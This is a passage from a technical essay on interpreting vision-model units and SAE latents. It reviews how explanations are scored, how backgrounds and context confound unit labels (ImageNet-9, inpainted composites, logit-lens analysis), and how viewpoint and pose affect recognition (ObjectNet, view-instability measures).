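One of their examples shows that an explanation can score well and still miss strong activations. A latent of a DINOv2 SAE got the explanation "green vegetation" and a score of 0.76, far above average. In the images the explanation was based on, a patch of grass had an activation of 5, while a leaf and a patch of blue sky with white clouds each had 6. The explanation predicts most of the latent's activity, but it doesn't cover the sky.

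Chiaburu and colleagues shuffled the captions to check that the scores depend on the content of the patches. For one SAE, the average score fell from 0.35 to −0.01, so the language model's original score did not come from the format of the task or from a good guess about typical activations. The control does not test whether the concept is the right one, because shuffling the captions also lowers the score of a confounded name.

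A further test compared the method with people. Sixteen participants gave usable answers for two latents from an SAE trained on bird photographs, one for branches and one for water. The participants saw the images themselves, wrote a concept, and then predicted activations on new images as low, medium or high. Across 14 images, the language model's scores correlated with the participants' at *r* = 0.62 (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.87). The language model predicted better than the average participant, scoring 0.66 against 0.51 on branches and 0.88 against 0.63 on water.

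The interval is wide enough to include a very weak relationship. More importantly, the 14 points are images from only two latents, both with a fairly clear concept. The result suggests that the same images are hard for people and the model, but it doesn't show whether the score would rank a few hundred latents by interpretability as people would.

The random images in step 3 raise the concern from the last section because this kind of sample failed the extra labels test. The problem is probably milder here because the correlation is computed over patches. A top image for "duck" also contains patches of grass and sky, which lower the score of a name like "outdoor scene". But a name like "animal" would still lose little of its score. Chiaburu and colleagues report that the most common words in their explanations were rather generic, which they partly attribute to the captions.

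### Scores that disagree

Chiaburu and colleagues computed six other common measures for the same 27 combinations of SAE, vision model and dataset, and found that the autointerpretability score did not correlate strongly with any of them. Four of the measures describe the SAE's list of directions or how its latents are used. Another is reconstruction quality, and the last, the *monosemanticity score*, measures the similarity among the images that activate a latent.

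The other measures were mostly inconsistent with one another. Only three of the 21 pairs had a correlation stronger than 0.6, positive or negative, and two of those had the opposite sign from what the theory behind SAEs predicts. For example, an SAE should in theory have few active latents and directions that overlap little, but the SAEs with fewer active latents tended to have more overlap.

Whether an SAE seems worthwhile can depend on the choice of score. On the last layer of DINOv2, the SAE's latents had a higher autointerpretability score than the original neurons (0.35 compared with 0.28) but a lower monosemanticity score (0.050 compared with 0.060).

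These correlations compare averages over whole SAEs, so two scores could still identify the same latents within an SAE as clear. Many of the 27 combinations also share an SAE type, model or dataset, so they are far fewer than 27 independent cases. Even so, a researcher who picks an SAE by one of these measures cannot assume that it does well on another.

### Choices that affect the name

Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend a probe dataset that resembles the training data, and the earlier version of their paper includes a way to measure the resemblance. They retrained only the last layer of the scene network on probe images to reproduce the network's original predictions. The retrained network matched those predictions on 75.7% of ADE20k images and 63.7% of Pascal images. For a bird classifier with probe images from the same source as its training data, the match was 89.3%. However, a probe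 dataset that closely resembles the training data also shares its confounds, so it helps to name units on a second dataset with different confounds as well. In the supplement, 54 of the 123 neurons kept the same or a similar name on both ADE20k and Pascal, which makes those names more trustworthy.

Negative examples should be chosen as carefully as positive ones. Nicolson and colleagues trained concept vectors on a network that detects skin cancer, using signs that dermatologists look for. With random images as negatives, the vectors were only 50–65% accurate. With images that experts had marked as lacking the sign, accuracy rose to 60–75%. Vectors for three confounds (dark borders, dark corners and a ruler in the picture) reached 80–90%. When a confound is this much easier to detect than the concept and often appears in the positive examples, the resulting vector can easily represent the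 confound instead. The negatives should therefore include the confound about as often as the positives do.

Network Dissection's two thresholds (0.5% of positions and an IoU of 0.04) are conventions. Bau and colleagues report that changing the IoU cutoff does not change how networks rank against each other, but the names of individual neurons can still be unstable. On ADE20k, neuron 383 in Ramaswamy and colleagues' network is a "bed" detector with an IoU of 0.069, but "curtain" scores 0.064. On Pascal, "curtain" scores 0.079 and "bed" only 0.010. Listing the two or three best names with their scores takes no extra computation and would have shown that "bed" was barely ahead on ADE20k.

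Finally, the highest of 1,197 scores is partly due to luck, so the winning name should be scored again on images that weren't used to choose it. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) does this with a separate set of 50,000 ImageNet photographs. Such a set should include images that fit one leading name but not another, such as ponds without ducks for a unit that could be "duck" or "water".

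## Measuring the influence of background and scene

If a dataset contains few photographs of ponds without ducks, researchers can make some by erasing the ducks. They can also paste those ducks onto grass. These edited images supply the rare cases in the duck-and-water table, but a model may respond to the editing as well as to the change of scene.

### Taking a photograph apart

The researcher starts with a mask of the object, which a person or a segmentation program draws, and measures the response to four kinds of picture:

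1. the original photograph
2. the object alone on a plain background
3. the background alone, with something filling the hole
4. the object on backgrounds from other photographs

The response can be a unit's value or the model's answer. No single comparison is enough, as these made-up values for three units show.

| | Duck on water | Duck on grass | Water alone | Grass alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
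| **Duck unit** | 6 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| **Water unit** | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| **Duck-on-water unit** | 6 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Erasing the duck from the pond identifies the water unit, because its value stays at 6, but lowers both the duck unit and the duck-on-water unit from 6 to 1. To distinguish those two, the duck must also be moved to grass, where the duck unit has a value of 5 and the duck-on-water unit has a value of 1. The *interaction* is the change in a unit's value from adding the duck to a water background minus the change from adding it to a grass background. It is (6 − 1) − (5 − 0) = 0 for the duck unit and (6 − 1) − (1 − 0) = 4 for the duck-on-water unit.

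Researchers can't assume that interactions between parts of a scene are small. *Similarities and differences between stimulus tuning in the inferotemporal visual cortex* (2016) compared neurons from a late stage of the visual system with units near the end of AlexNet. When two objects appeared together, most neurons' responses were about the average of their responses to each object alone. The responses of AlexNet's units varied more and were typically above that average, so a unit's responses to the parts of a scene don't reliably predict its response to the whole.

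### ImageNet-9

Much of the later work builds on a test in *Noise or Signal* (Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues, 2020). They grouped ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes, such as dog, bird and insect, to make a dataset called ImageNet-9, on which random guessing is right 11% of the time. They then made seven altered versions. Three remove the object, and one puts it on a black background. The other three put it on a background from another photograph: one of the same class (*Mixed-Same*), one of a random class (*Mixed-Rand*) or one of the next class on the list, so the background never matches the object (*Mixed-Next*).

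The table gives the accuracy of two ResNet-50 networks, one trained on all of ImageNet and the other only on ImageNet photographs of the nine classes.

| Test pictures | Trained on ImageNet | Trained on nine classes |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 96.2% | 96.3% |
| Mixed-Same | 82.3% | 89.9% |
| Mixed-Rand | 76.3% | 75.6% |
| Background only | 17.8% | 43.6% |

Xiao and colleagues measure dependence on the background as the difference in accuracy between Mixed-Same and Mixed-Rand, which is 6.0 points for the first network and 14.3 for the second. Across all the networks they tested, the difference was 6 to 14 points after training on ImageNet and 13 to 22 after training on the nine classes.

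Mixed-Same is the control because its images have the same rough edges and traces of the original background as those in Mixed-Rand. Without it, the ImageNet network would seem to lose 19.9 points from a random background, more than three times the controlled figure. Pasting accounts for part of the other 13.9 points. Some may reflect mismatched scenes, because "bird" covers 52 kinds of bird and a duck can appear on an ostrich's background. The controlled figure could therefore be somewhat too low.

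Xiao and colleagues report that a network trained on ImageNet-9 needed the background to classify about 35% of the pictures, which it got right in the original and wrong in Mixed-Rand. This result does not control for the effect of pasting. The network's accuracy fell from 86.0% on the original pictures to 73.8% on Mixed-Same and 53.6% on Mixed-Rand, so the 35% includes pictures that the network misclassified because of the pasting.

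They also found that 87.5% of objects had at least one background that made the classifier answer with the background's class. This is a worst case over many backgrounds. Even the most misleading insect background fooled the classifier on only about half of the objects that were not insects.

Training on sixteen times as many photographs raised accuracy but hardly changed the dependence on background. Training on Mixed-Rand pictures nearly eliminated that dependence, with scores of 71.3% on Mixed-Same and 71.5% on Mixed-Rand. However, it lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs to 73.2%, compared with 86.0% for the network trained on the originals.

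### Filling the hole

The way the object is removed can change the result a great deal. Xiao and colleagues removed it in three ways. The ResNet-50 trained on the nine classes recognized 34.0% of the pictures when a black box covered the object, 43.6% when strips of background covered the box, and 55.8% when only the object's silhouette was black. A silhouette shows the object's shape and leaves more of the scene visible than a box does.

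Covering an object with a box can still suggest the object's size. A network trained only on objects against black backgrounds scored about 23% on background-only pictures. Xiao and colleagues attribute this score to the size of the box. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) fills the object's area with the dataset's average background to avoid leaving its shape behind. If the filled area follows the object's outline, the shape can still be visible against a textured scene.

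Covering part of a picture with a plain fill also creates an image unlike anything in the training data. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) found that covering a small part of a picture could make a convolutional network give a wrong answer, regardless of which part was covered. In an example reproduced in the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), the network labelled a photograph of a flatworm with scattered squares missing as a "crossword puzzle". A vision transformer kept its original answer or gave a reasonable one.

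The shape of the missing area also affects the results. *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022) reports that removing random small squares lowered ResNet-50's accuracy faster than removing the most important regions. It proposes masking the network's intermediate values along with the image, which changed the network's predictions less than black or gray fills did.

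Inpainting programs fill the hole left by a removed object with plausible scenery, so the result looks more natural. Xiao and colleagues avoided programs that learn from photographs, because such a program might learn to fill a hole on a flower with an insect. The background-only picture would then contain the kind of object that the researcher had removed.

*How Far Is Too Far?* (Bersch, Tran and Roig, 2026) used a learned inpainting program, but a person chose each area to remove, repeated the process when necessary and inspected the result. Automatic inpainting had often produced repeated textures, impossible structures or remains of the object. Inspection catches visible faults but may miss subtler ones. A duck's reflection is also easy to overlook because it lies outside the duck's mask.

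Testing several background fills shows whether a conclusion depends on one of them. Bersch and colleagues put objects on black, on white, and on noise with a natural balance of coarse and fine detail. Accuracy varied little among the three, so these results are unlikely to depend on something peculiar to black pixels.

### Size, placement and pasting

Li (2026), in *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images*, tested 40 ImageNet classifiers on eight kinds of object and eight kinds of background. Each object appears once on every kind of background, centered and scaled so that its longer side spans 134 of the picture's 224 pixels. This keeps a background from looking harmful merely because its objects were smaller. The results hold only for centered objects of that size. Random sizes and positions would cover more cases, but averaging out the added variation would take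 more pictures.

To measure the effect of pasting alone, Li pasted each object back onto its own background. The main tests excluded any classifier whose number of correct answers changed by more than 8 out of 800. Of the 20 classifiers reserved for those tests, 18 passed on one set of photographs and 14 on another. The check compares totals, so a classifier that gained 50 correct answers and lost 50 others would pass. Li also tested the effect of the edges by blurring the masks or trimming them by a pixel, which changed the main result by no more than 0.3 points.

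The table shows how some of the backgrounds changed accuracy, in percentage points, compared with the same objects on gray. The figures are averages over the other 20 classifiers.

| | Sky | Grass | Sea | Building |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Airplane** | −5.5 | −44.1 | −36.5 | −51.3 |
| **Truck** | −0.5 | −18.9 | −21.4 | −6.5 |
| **Cat** | −6.2 | −23.9 | −23.7 | −13.5 |
| **Dog** | −0.4 | +0.3 | +0.4 | −2.1 |

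A researcher who tested only dogs would conclude that the background makes no difference. Dogs may have had an advantage, because Li adds up the probabilities of all the ImageNet classes under each label and ImageNet has more than 100 dog breeds. If a classifier spread its probability over many classes, "dog" could get the highest total simply because it includes more of them.

Rarity doesn't fully explain the pattern either. Buildings are the worst background for airplanes, yet they appear in 37% of the airplane photographs in COCO, the collection Li used. Those buildings are probably on the horizon at an airport, whereas Li's backgrounds are almost entirely one material.

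Li also searched for the hardest combination of objects and backgrounds, with each object given its own background. The worst of 40,320 combinations would produce low accuracy partly by chance, so Li selected it using half of the classifiers and tested the other half on it with new photographs. For the 14 classifiers that passed the pasting check, accuracy averaged 50.3% over random combinations and 43.7% on the hardest one. Some combinations therefore reduce accuracy for many classifiers, and a shared set of backgrounds can be used to compare models. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) takes this approach with 33 ImageNet classes on the same generated backgrounds.

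### Grading the mismatch

Mixed-Same and Mixed-Rand only allow a comparison between matching and random backgrounds. Bersch and colleagues built ImageNet-OOC1k, a dataset in which the mismatch between object and background varies by degrees. Its 1,137 inpainted backgrounds and 12,321 cut-out objects from 918 ImageNet classes allow about 14 million pairings. The main experiment used 953,862 of these pairings, on 260 backgrounds.

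Each background keeps the class of the object that the researchers removed from it. They measure how well a new object fits by the distance between its class and that original class:

1. The last layer of an image classifier has a list of weights for each class. Call the list for class *i* *u*ᵢ. The classifier scores an image by multiplying these weights with the image's representation.
2. For two classes, compute *D*ᵢⱼ = 1 − *u*ᵢ · *u*ⱼ / (‖*u*ᵢ‖ ‖*u*ⱼ‖). This is 0 if their weights point in the same direction and grows as they diverge.
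3. Repeat for ten classifiers, put their distances on a common scale and average them.
4. For each background, rank the other classes from nearest to farthest.

For a pond that used to contain a duck, other water birds would come early in the ranking and most furniture much later.

The researchers tested 35 models, including convolutional networks, vision transformers and a version of CLIP. Putting objects on neutral backgrounds lowered accuracy by about 12 to 16 points compared with the original photographs. The comparison has no control like Mixed-Same, so this drop includes any damage from cutting out the objects and using an unfamiliar fill, as well as the loss of useful scenery.

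After an inpainting program replaced the object in each image, six representative models still named the object's class 13.3% of the time on average, compared with 0.1% for random guessing among 1,000 classes. About a quarter of the wrong answers were among the 25 classes nearest to the correct one. When the researchers shuffled the classes among the backgrounds, that share was 2.9%. Backgrounds thus carry information about which objects usually appear in them, though traces of the object, or content added by the inpainting program, could also have contributed to these results.

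When objects appeared on other backgrounds, accuracy fell with distance in every model. It was about 9 to 19 points lower for the 25 farthest classes than for the 25 nearest, with an average difference of 14.5. This comparison is better controlled than the one with neutral backgrounds because all its pictures are composites.

The artefacts could still have varied with distance, so the team checked 18 properties of the composites, such as the object's size, position and outline. None had a correlation with distance above 0.03. However, some cut-outs are harder to recognize on any background, and these were not spread evenly across the distances. After adjusting for this and for background, size and position, the average decline was 9.9 points. Also adjusting for the contrast at the object's edges barely changed this figure. Bersch and colleagues concede that they cannot fully separate the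 meaning of a pairing from its visual compatibility, since a fish in a living room may have the wrong lighting as well as the wrong surroundings.

Accuracy fell with distance on average, but it tended to rise on 76 of the 260 backgrounds. Nature scenes mostly showed the decline, while rises were more common in places such as rooms and streets, and the researchers do not know why.

### Is the measure of distance circular?

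The experiment uses distances derived from classifiers to predict how classifiers behave. A simple model shows why this is a problem. Suppose that a picture's representation is the sum of an object part and a background part, and that the background part points along the weights of its original class with strength α. If the weights have length 1, the background adds α(1 − *D*) to the score of the object's class, where *D* is the distance between the two classes, so similar classes get a larger boost than distant ones. Similar classes are also easier to confuse, which counteracts this effect, but a decline with distance would not be surprising.

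Bersch and colleagues first tested for direct overlap. Accuracy fell by 15.4 points in the models whose weights had helped to define the distances and by 13.3 points in models from unrelated families. Models generally did not decline more along distances defined by their own weights than along those defined by other models. Seven of the eight models that allowed this comparison lost an average of 11.4 points along their own distances and 11.1 along the others. ResNet-101 lost 24.3 points along its own distances, but the rest of the models also declined steeply along them, by 20.5 points.

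They then reordered the same composites by other kinds of distance.

| Source of the distances | Accuracy from nearest to farthest |
|---|---|
| Weights of ten ImageNet classifiers | Falls by 14.5 points |
| Classifiers trained on DINOv1, DINOv2 and MAE representations | Falls by 12.0 points |
| Similarity of photographs in DINOv2 | Falls, then rises to about 2 points above the start |
| Similarity of class names in CLIP's text encoder | Falls, then rises above the start |
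| Steps between classes in WordNet, a dictionary of related words | Falls, then rises |

DINOv1, DINOv2 and MAE learn without labels, but the researchers used ImageNet labels to train the classifiers on top. Every scale that produces a steady decline therefore comes from learning to distinguish ImageNet classes. The two DINOv2 scales use the same representation but give different curves.

These tests rule out the narrow worry that each model only reflects its own weights, but they do not support the broader claim in the paper's title that recognition declines steadily with "semantic distance". Recognition does not decline steadily with distance as measured by WordNet or the similarity of class names, two ordinary measures of meaning. The finding is about how far apart classes are for a network that has to distinguish them.

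### Object evidence that the prediction misses

When a model fails on a composite, it may have missed the object, or detected it and still given another answer. Bersch and colleagues examined this in ViT-B/16, a vision transformer that predicts from a summary vector, the *CLS token*, which gathers information from 196 image patches. They applied the final classifier directly to each patch vector, a technique called the *logit lens*, to see which class it assigned to each patch.

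The model classified 57.2% of 75,000 composites correctly. In about a third of its errors, at least 20 patches favored the correct class. The team calls these errors *found-but-lost*. The correct class was almost always among the model's top five answers and usually second. In the last layer, the patches moved further toward the object's class while the CLS token moved away from it.

Some of these errors can be corrected. In many of them, the patches that favored the runner-up formed a tighter cluster than those that favored the winner. The researchers swapped the two answers in such cases if the scores were close and the classes dissimilar. This corrected 4,277 found-but-lost errors and made 456 correct answers wrong. Together with a few hundred other corrections, the swaps raised accuracy by 5.7 points, but the researchers had chosen the thresholds on the same images. The same thresholds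 raised accuracy by only 0.9 to 1.9 points in four other transformers.

A patch's prediction can reflect information from elsewhere in the picture. The average object covers about 10% of the picture, or roughly 20 patches, but about 142 patches favored the object's class in the model's clearest successes, and about 54 did in found-but-lost cases. In the clearest successes, most of those patches must lie outside the object and have received the information through attention. The analysis therefore shows that many patch vectors contained information about the correct class, but not that those patches showed the object.

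Found-but-lost errors also explain only a small part of the decline with distance. They became only modestly more common as distance grew, and in most of the additional errors, few patches favored the correct class. Bersch and colleagues say they have not established why the final prediction does not reflect the evidence in found-but-lost errors.

### When background is legitimate evidence

Relying on the background is sometimes useful. People use the surroundings to identify partly hidden objects, as *Context in object detection* (2025) notes in a review of the field. Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas (2025), in *Robust Context-Aware Object Recognition*, give the example of a dog that is hard to identify without its owners in the picture. They also show that context can mislead, using a picture of a cheetah after a snowfall in South Africa, which a model could mistake for a snow leopard.

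They compared accuracy on whole pictures with accuracy on crops around a detected object, without retraining the models.

| Model | Test set | Whole picture | Object crop |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | ImageNet | 82.4% | 82.2% |
| ConvNeXt | ObjectNet (unusual backgrounds and angles) | 25.7% | 39.3% |
| SigLIP 2 | ImageNet | 82.1% | 77.2% |
| SigLIP 2 | ImageNet-A (photographs that fool classifiers) | 60.9% | 64.6% |
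| BioCLIP | Fungus species | 18.6% | 13.6% |

Cropping hurts accuracy when the background is informative, as with fungi that grow in particular places, and often helps when it is misleading. But cropping also enlarges the object, and a detector can select the wrong part of the picture. On ObjectNet, cropping to the center raised ConvNeXt's accuracy to 37.5%, most of the way to 39.3%. This gain may come as much from the larger object as from the missing background.

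Researchers often call the influence of background "spurious" without explaining why. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, reviewed 287 papers on spurious correlations. The most common objection to a correlation was that it would not hold in new data (44% of papers). Other objections were that it was irrelevant to the task (36%), that it could cause harm (28%) or that a person would not use it (18%). Some papers gave several reasons. Only 4% used a causal definition.

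These objections can conflict. Water is a useful clue to a duck in most places, so it may generalize well, and birdwatchers use it too. It is a poor clue when the camera is in a farmyard. Bell and Wang question the common assumption that only the object's own pixels are relevant. An ImageNet photograph labeled "tench" may show an angler holding the fish, and the angler is irrelevant only because the task requires a single label.

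Whether the background is a confound for a unit depends on the unit's label. Water is a confound for a unit labeled "duck", even if using it makes the model more accurate. For latent 4,021, which is labeled "open water", the background is the feature and ducks are the confound. Finding that a unit labeled "duck" responds to water shows that the label is wrong, not that the model has a fault.

### From accuracy to a unit

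Accuracy cannot show which of these labels is right because it measures only whether the correct class has the highest score. If moving a duck from water to grass lowers the "duck" score from 9 to 6 while the next class stays at 5, the model still answers "duck", even though its score fell by a third. If the next class were at 7, the same drop would make the answer wrong.

A model can also carry more information about backgrounds than another model while depending on them less. Xiao and colleagues found that networks with higher ImageNet accuracy were better at classifying images from the background alone, but also tended to lose less accuracy when the background changed. Some units in these networks may respond strongly to scenery even though the networks' classifications are fairly robust to background changes.

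Li's grid of objects and backgrounds also works for a unit if each cell holds the unit's average value instead of an accuracy. A duck unit should have high values across the whole duck row, whatever the background, and a water unit should have high values down the whole water column. A unit that responds only to ducks on water will have a high value only in the cell where that row and column meet.

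For a patch-level unit, it also matters where the researcher reads the value. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, ran classifiers on pairs of pictures with and without a cue such as the usual background. At each layer they measured two things:

- *Locality* is the share of the difference between the two representations that lies where the cue was in the picture.
- *Withdrawability* is the share of the cue's effect on the class score that disappears when the values at that location are replaced with those from the picture without the cue. A value of 1 means that the replacement undoes the whole effect.

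Locality fell at earlier layers than withdrawability. The background's influence had already spread beyond its own area, but replacing the values in that area could still undo most of the effect until later layers. Wang and Lu kept only pairs in which removing the cue clearly lowered the class score, so their results show how such an influence spreads but not how often it occurs.

A unit that is active on the duck's patches may depend on the pond. To test this, the researcher can swap the background while keeping the duck's pixels and position fixed, then compare the unit's values on patches that lie entirely inside the duck. Any change comes from outside those patches, either from the new scene or from the pasted edge. Pasting the duck back onto its original pond shows how much the edge contributes.

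If the SAE uses TopK, the researcher should also record a latent's activation before the TopK step, because a new background can push a duck latent out of the top *K* without changing that activation.

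## Measuring the influence of viewpoint, size and pose

Pasting a duck onto grass changes only the background, but photographs of ducks in different settings usually also differ in how the duck appears. A duck on a lawn tends to be closer to the camera than a duck on a lake, and the photographer looks down at it rather than across the water. If a unit responds less to ducks on lawns, the cause could be the grass, the viewing angle or the duck's size in the image.

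*Viewpoint* is where the camera is relative to the object, *pose* is how the object is turned or arranged, and *size* here means how much of the frame the object fills. Turning a chair by 30 degrees and walking 30 degrees around it reveal the same side of the chair, but walking also changes the background.

### Which views photographs show

*ObjectNet* (Barbu, Mayo and colleagues, 2019) points out that large datasets draw mostly on sites such as Flickr, where people post pictures they want others to see. Few people post pictures of the underside of a chair. *Objaverse* (2022) gives the example of a television, which hardly anyone would photograph from the floor behind it.

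*ImageNet-X* (Youbi Idrissi, Bouchacourt and colleagues, 2023) examined what varies in ImageNet. Annotators compared each of the 50,000 validation photographs with three prototypes of the same class, which were the photographs that a ResNet-50 classified correctly with the most confidence. They marked which of 16 factors differed, selecting pose for about 80% of the photographs and background about as often.

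The 80% figure makes ImageNet sound more varied than it is. The pose factor includes differences such as "facing left", so a dog facing left counts as a change of pose if the prototypes face right. The figure means that most photographs differ in pose from three typical ones, and a class could reach it with no pictures taken from behind or below.

Youbi Idrissi and colleagues then picked the main factor for each photograph and computed an *error ratio* for each factor:

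error ratio = (1 − accuracy on photographs with that factor) / (1 − overall accuracy).

If a model misclassifies 20% of all photographs but 30% of those that differ mainly in texture, its error ratio for texture is 1.5. Across 2,200 models, texture, subcategory (such as an unusual breed) and objects blocking the view were the factors most strongly associated with errors. Models did comparatively well when the main difference was pose or background.

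The ratios depend partly on which factors vary most in which classes. For instance, dogs vary more than average in pose and background, so the ratio for pose partly reflects how hard dogs are to classify. The ratios also cover only the poses in ImageNet.

### Invariance and orderly change

A unit can be good even if its value depends on the viewpoint. The table gives made-up values for three units as a camera circles a duck from the front (0°) to the back (180°).

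| | 0° | 30° | 60° | 90° | 120° | 150° | 180° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Duck unit** | 5 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| **Profile unit** | 0 | 1 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| **Erratic unit** | 5 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 1 | 5 | 0 |

The duck unit's response is nearly invariant over this range. The profile unit's response peaks when the duck is side-on and falls off smoothly as the duck turns in either direction. It resembles the curve detectors in InceptionV1, where, as a curve rotates, one detector's response falls while the next one's rises. The label "duck seen from the side" fits the profile unit well, while "duck" is too broad. A model would need units like this to determine which way a duck is facing.

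The erratic unit fits neither description. A researcher who tested it only at 0°, 60°, 90° and 150° would measure 5, 6, 6 and 5 and conclude that it is invariant. Telling the two kinds of change apart requires testing angles that are close together and cover a wide range.

Top images are unlikely to distinguish the duck unit from the profile unit. If people mostly photograph ducks from the side, both units will have ducks in profile as their top images.

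### ObjectNet

Barbu and colleagues built a test set in which the viewpoint, rotation and background of an object depend as little as possible on what the object is. Pinto and colleagues had controlled such properties by rendering cars and planes. ObjectNet uses real objects, which paid workers photographed in their own homes:

1. A worker sees ten household objects described in words and picks one that is available.
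2. A phone app assigns a room (kitchen, living room, bedroom or bathroom), one of 50 rotations, and a camera angle (from the top, from the side or at 45 degrees), all at random.
3. The app shows a box with labeled faces, such as the front and top of a chair, turning into the required position.
4. The worker lines the object up with the box on the phone's screen and takes the picture.

Workers posed objects to within about 20 degrees. Nearly 6,000 of them took 95,824 pictures, and 50,000 passed the checks. In 23% of the pictures, the worker had photographed a screen instead of a real object. The pictures cover 313 classes, 113 of which are also in ImageNet.

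The researchers tested six leading ImageNet classifiers from 2012 to 2018 on the shared classes. Performance was 40–45% lower than on ImageNet's photographs of those classes.

Viewpoint does not account for all of this drop, since rotation and background changed too. *ObjectNet Dataset* (2020), a reanalysis, speculates that ObjectNet's scenes also contain more objects. *Complementary datasets to COCO for object detection* (2022) reports that running the classifiers on the isolated object instead of the whole scene improved performance by 20–30%. Much of the drop may therefore have come from clutter or objects that filled too little of the frame.

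Barbu and colleagues acknowledge that all their objects are indoor ones that a person can move. They also note that some are hard to balance in odd positions, so pose still depends somewhat on class.

Recent models have largely closed the gap. The table gives their accuracy at matching a photograph to a class name without training on the test's classes.

| Model | ImageNet | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|
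| Perception Encoder, largest | 85.4% | 88.2% |
| SigLIP 2, 1.1 billion parameters | 85.0% | 88.0% |
| SigLIP 2, 0.3 billion | 83.1% | 84.4% |
| DINOv3 with an added text encoder, 0.3 billion | 82.3% | 80.5% |
| MoE-ViE, 0.1 billion active | 79.3% | 74.4% |
| Perception Encoder, 0.1 billion | 78.4% | 71.9% |

The DINOv3 row comes from *DINOv3* (2025), the MoE-ViE row from *MoE-ViE* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026), and the rest from *Perception Encoder* (2025). Small models still score several points lower on ObjectNet than on ImageNet, while the largest score higher on ObjectNet.

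That does not make odd views easier than ordinary ones, because the ObjectNet scores in *Perception Encoder* cover only the 113 classes shared with ImageNet, and choosing among these is easier than choosing among ImageNet's 1,000. Training sets of billions of web images may also include some of ObjectNet's pictures, which are public. Barbu and colleagues anticipated this and gave every picture a one-pixel red border so that people could recognize copies in a training set.

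A high score also does not show that any single unit is invariant. A model could recognize chairs from every side by using one unit for chairs seen from the front and another for chairs seen from above.

### Measuring viewpoint instability

Michalkiewicz, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Not all Views are Created Equal*, measured how much a representation changes when the camera moves slightly. For a view *v*, they take the set *N* of neighboring views and compute

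ins(*v*) = (1/|*N*|) Σ *d*(*f*(*v*), *f*(*u*)), summed over every *u* in *N*.

Here *f*(*v*) is the representation of view *v*, and *d* is the cosine distance (1 minus the cosine similarity). The instability is therefore the average distance between a view's representation and those of its neighbors.

Suppose a representation has only two numbers. A view has the representation (1, 0), and the views on either side have (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8). All three have length 1, so the neighbors' cosine similarities to the first view are 0.8 and 0.6, the distances are 0.2 and 0.4, and the instability is 0.3. If the neighbors were (0.96, 0.28) and (0.96, −0.28), both distances and the instability would be 0.04.

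A low score does not imply invariance, because the measure detects erratic change between neighboring views but misses smooth change. If a representation turns by 5 degrees each time the camera moves by 5 degrees, the distance between neighbors is 1 − cos 5°, or about 0.004, so every view counts as very stable. Yet the front and back of the object have opposite representations, at the largest possible distance of 2.

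The researchers applied it to nine models, including CLIP, SigLIP, DINO and DINOv2, on two image collections. The first has 590,400 images of 8,200 household products, with each product rendered from 72 directions 5 degrees apart. The second has about 1.5 million real photographs of roughly 19,000 objects, taken from videos that workers filmed while walking around each object.

A view counted as unstable if its score was above the 97th percentile for that model and collection. This fixes the share of unstable views at about 3%, so their number can't be used to judge which model is more stable.

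Next, they divided each model's unstable views into two clusters. The tighter cluster consisted mostly of *accidental* views, in which the camera happens to line up with the object in a way that hides its shape, such as a painting seen exactly edge-on. The looser cluster held other unusual views, such as objects that appear upside down. The table shows how often CLIP identified the object.

| | Stable | Unusual | Accidental |
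|---|---|---|---|
| Renderings, correct category in CLIP's top five | 68.7% | 42.6% | 3.0% |
| Renderings, CLIP's first answer correct | 40.2% | 22.5% | 0.8% |
| Photographs, CLIP's first answer correct | 78.6% | 68.5% | 48.4% |
| Renderings, linear classifier trained on CLIP's representations | 89.6% | 74.0% | 63.2% |

Michalkiewicz and colleagues prefer the top-five figures for the renderings because some of the 103 product categories overlap. Five random guesses out of 103 would include the correct category 4.9% of the time. CLIP did worse than that on accidental views, so it must have favored particular wrong categories. In one of the paper's examples, a language model that uses CLIP to process images described a dresser as a book.

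The last row suggests that accidental views do contain some useful information. A linear classifier trained on other products classified 63.2% of these views correctly from the same representations. One likely explanation is that most accidental views are of flat products, so a classifier trained on this collection can learn that a thin line usually means wall art. CLIP has to match the line to a category name without that help.

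### Why accidental views are a special case

When a camera faces the edge of a painting, the picture on the canvas isn't visible. If the camera moves 5 degrees, part of the picture comes into view. The image now gives much more evidence of what the object is, so a large change in the representation is correct. A "painting" unit that has low activation on the edge-on view has not failed, because a person who saw only that image could not identify the object.

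An invariance claim covers objects that are plainly visible, so accidental views do not refute it. Unusual views, such as the back of a television, do count as tests of the claim, because the object's shape is visible even though photographs rarely show it from that side.

The nine models' behavior supports this distinction. Michalkiewicz and colleagues compared the models' lists of stable, accidental and unusual views by intersection over union, where 1 means identical lists. The average was 0.99 for stable views, 0.52 for accidental ones and 0.12 for unusual ones. The 0.99 means little, because two models that each marked a random 3% of views as unstable would still get about 0.94 for the remaining 97%. But the gap between 0.52 and 0.12 is informative, and it makes sense if accidental views depend on the object's geometry and unusual views depend on each model's training data.

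The sorting of views into clusters is rough. One person labeled 1,000 accidental and 1,000 other views, and the clusters agreed with those labels 78.3% of the time on average. CLIP's clusters agreed 68.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When the researchers counted every unstable view as accidental, average agreement rose to 89.8%, so many views in the "unusual" cluster must have looked accidental to the annotator. CLIP's 42.6% on unusual views is therefore probably too low an estimate for objects whose shape is visible.

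A researcher who uses the model's own representations to decide which views are accidental risks excusing real failures. It is safer to show people each view on its own and drop the views in which they can't recognize the object, before looking at the unit's values.

### When a change of view looks like a change of background

CounterAnimal contains photographs of 45 kinds of animal, with an "easy" and a "hard" set for each kind. The two sets show different backgrounds, and CLIP is less accurate on the hard one. *Concept Regions Matter* reports that the flamingos in the two sets also stand in different poses, so something other than the background could cause the difference in accuracy.

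The paper introduces a method for finding which part of a picture CLIP relied on:

1. Group the picture's patches into clusters with similar vectors. The paper's examples have seven clusters, which tend to follow things like the bird, the water and the sky.
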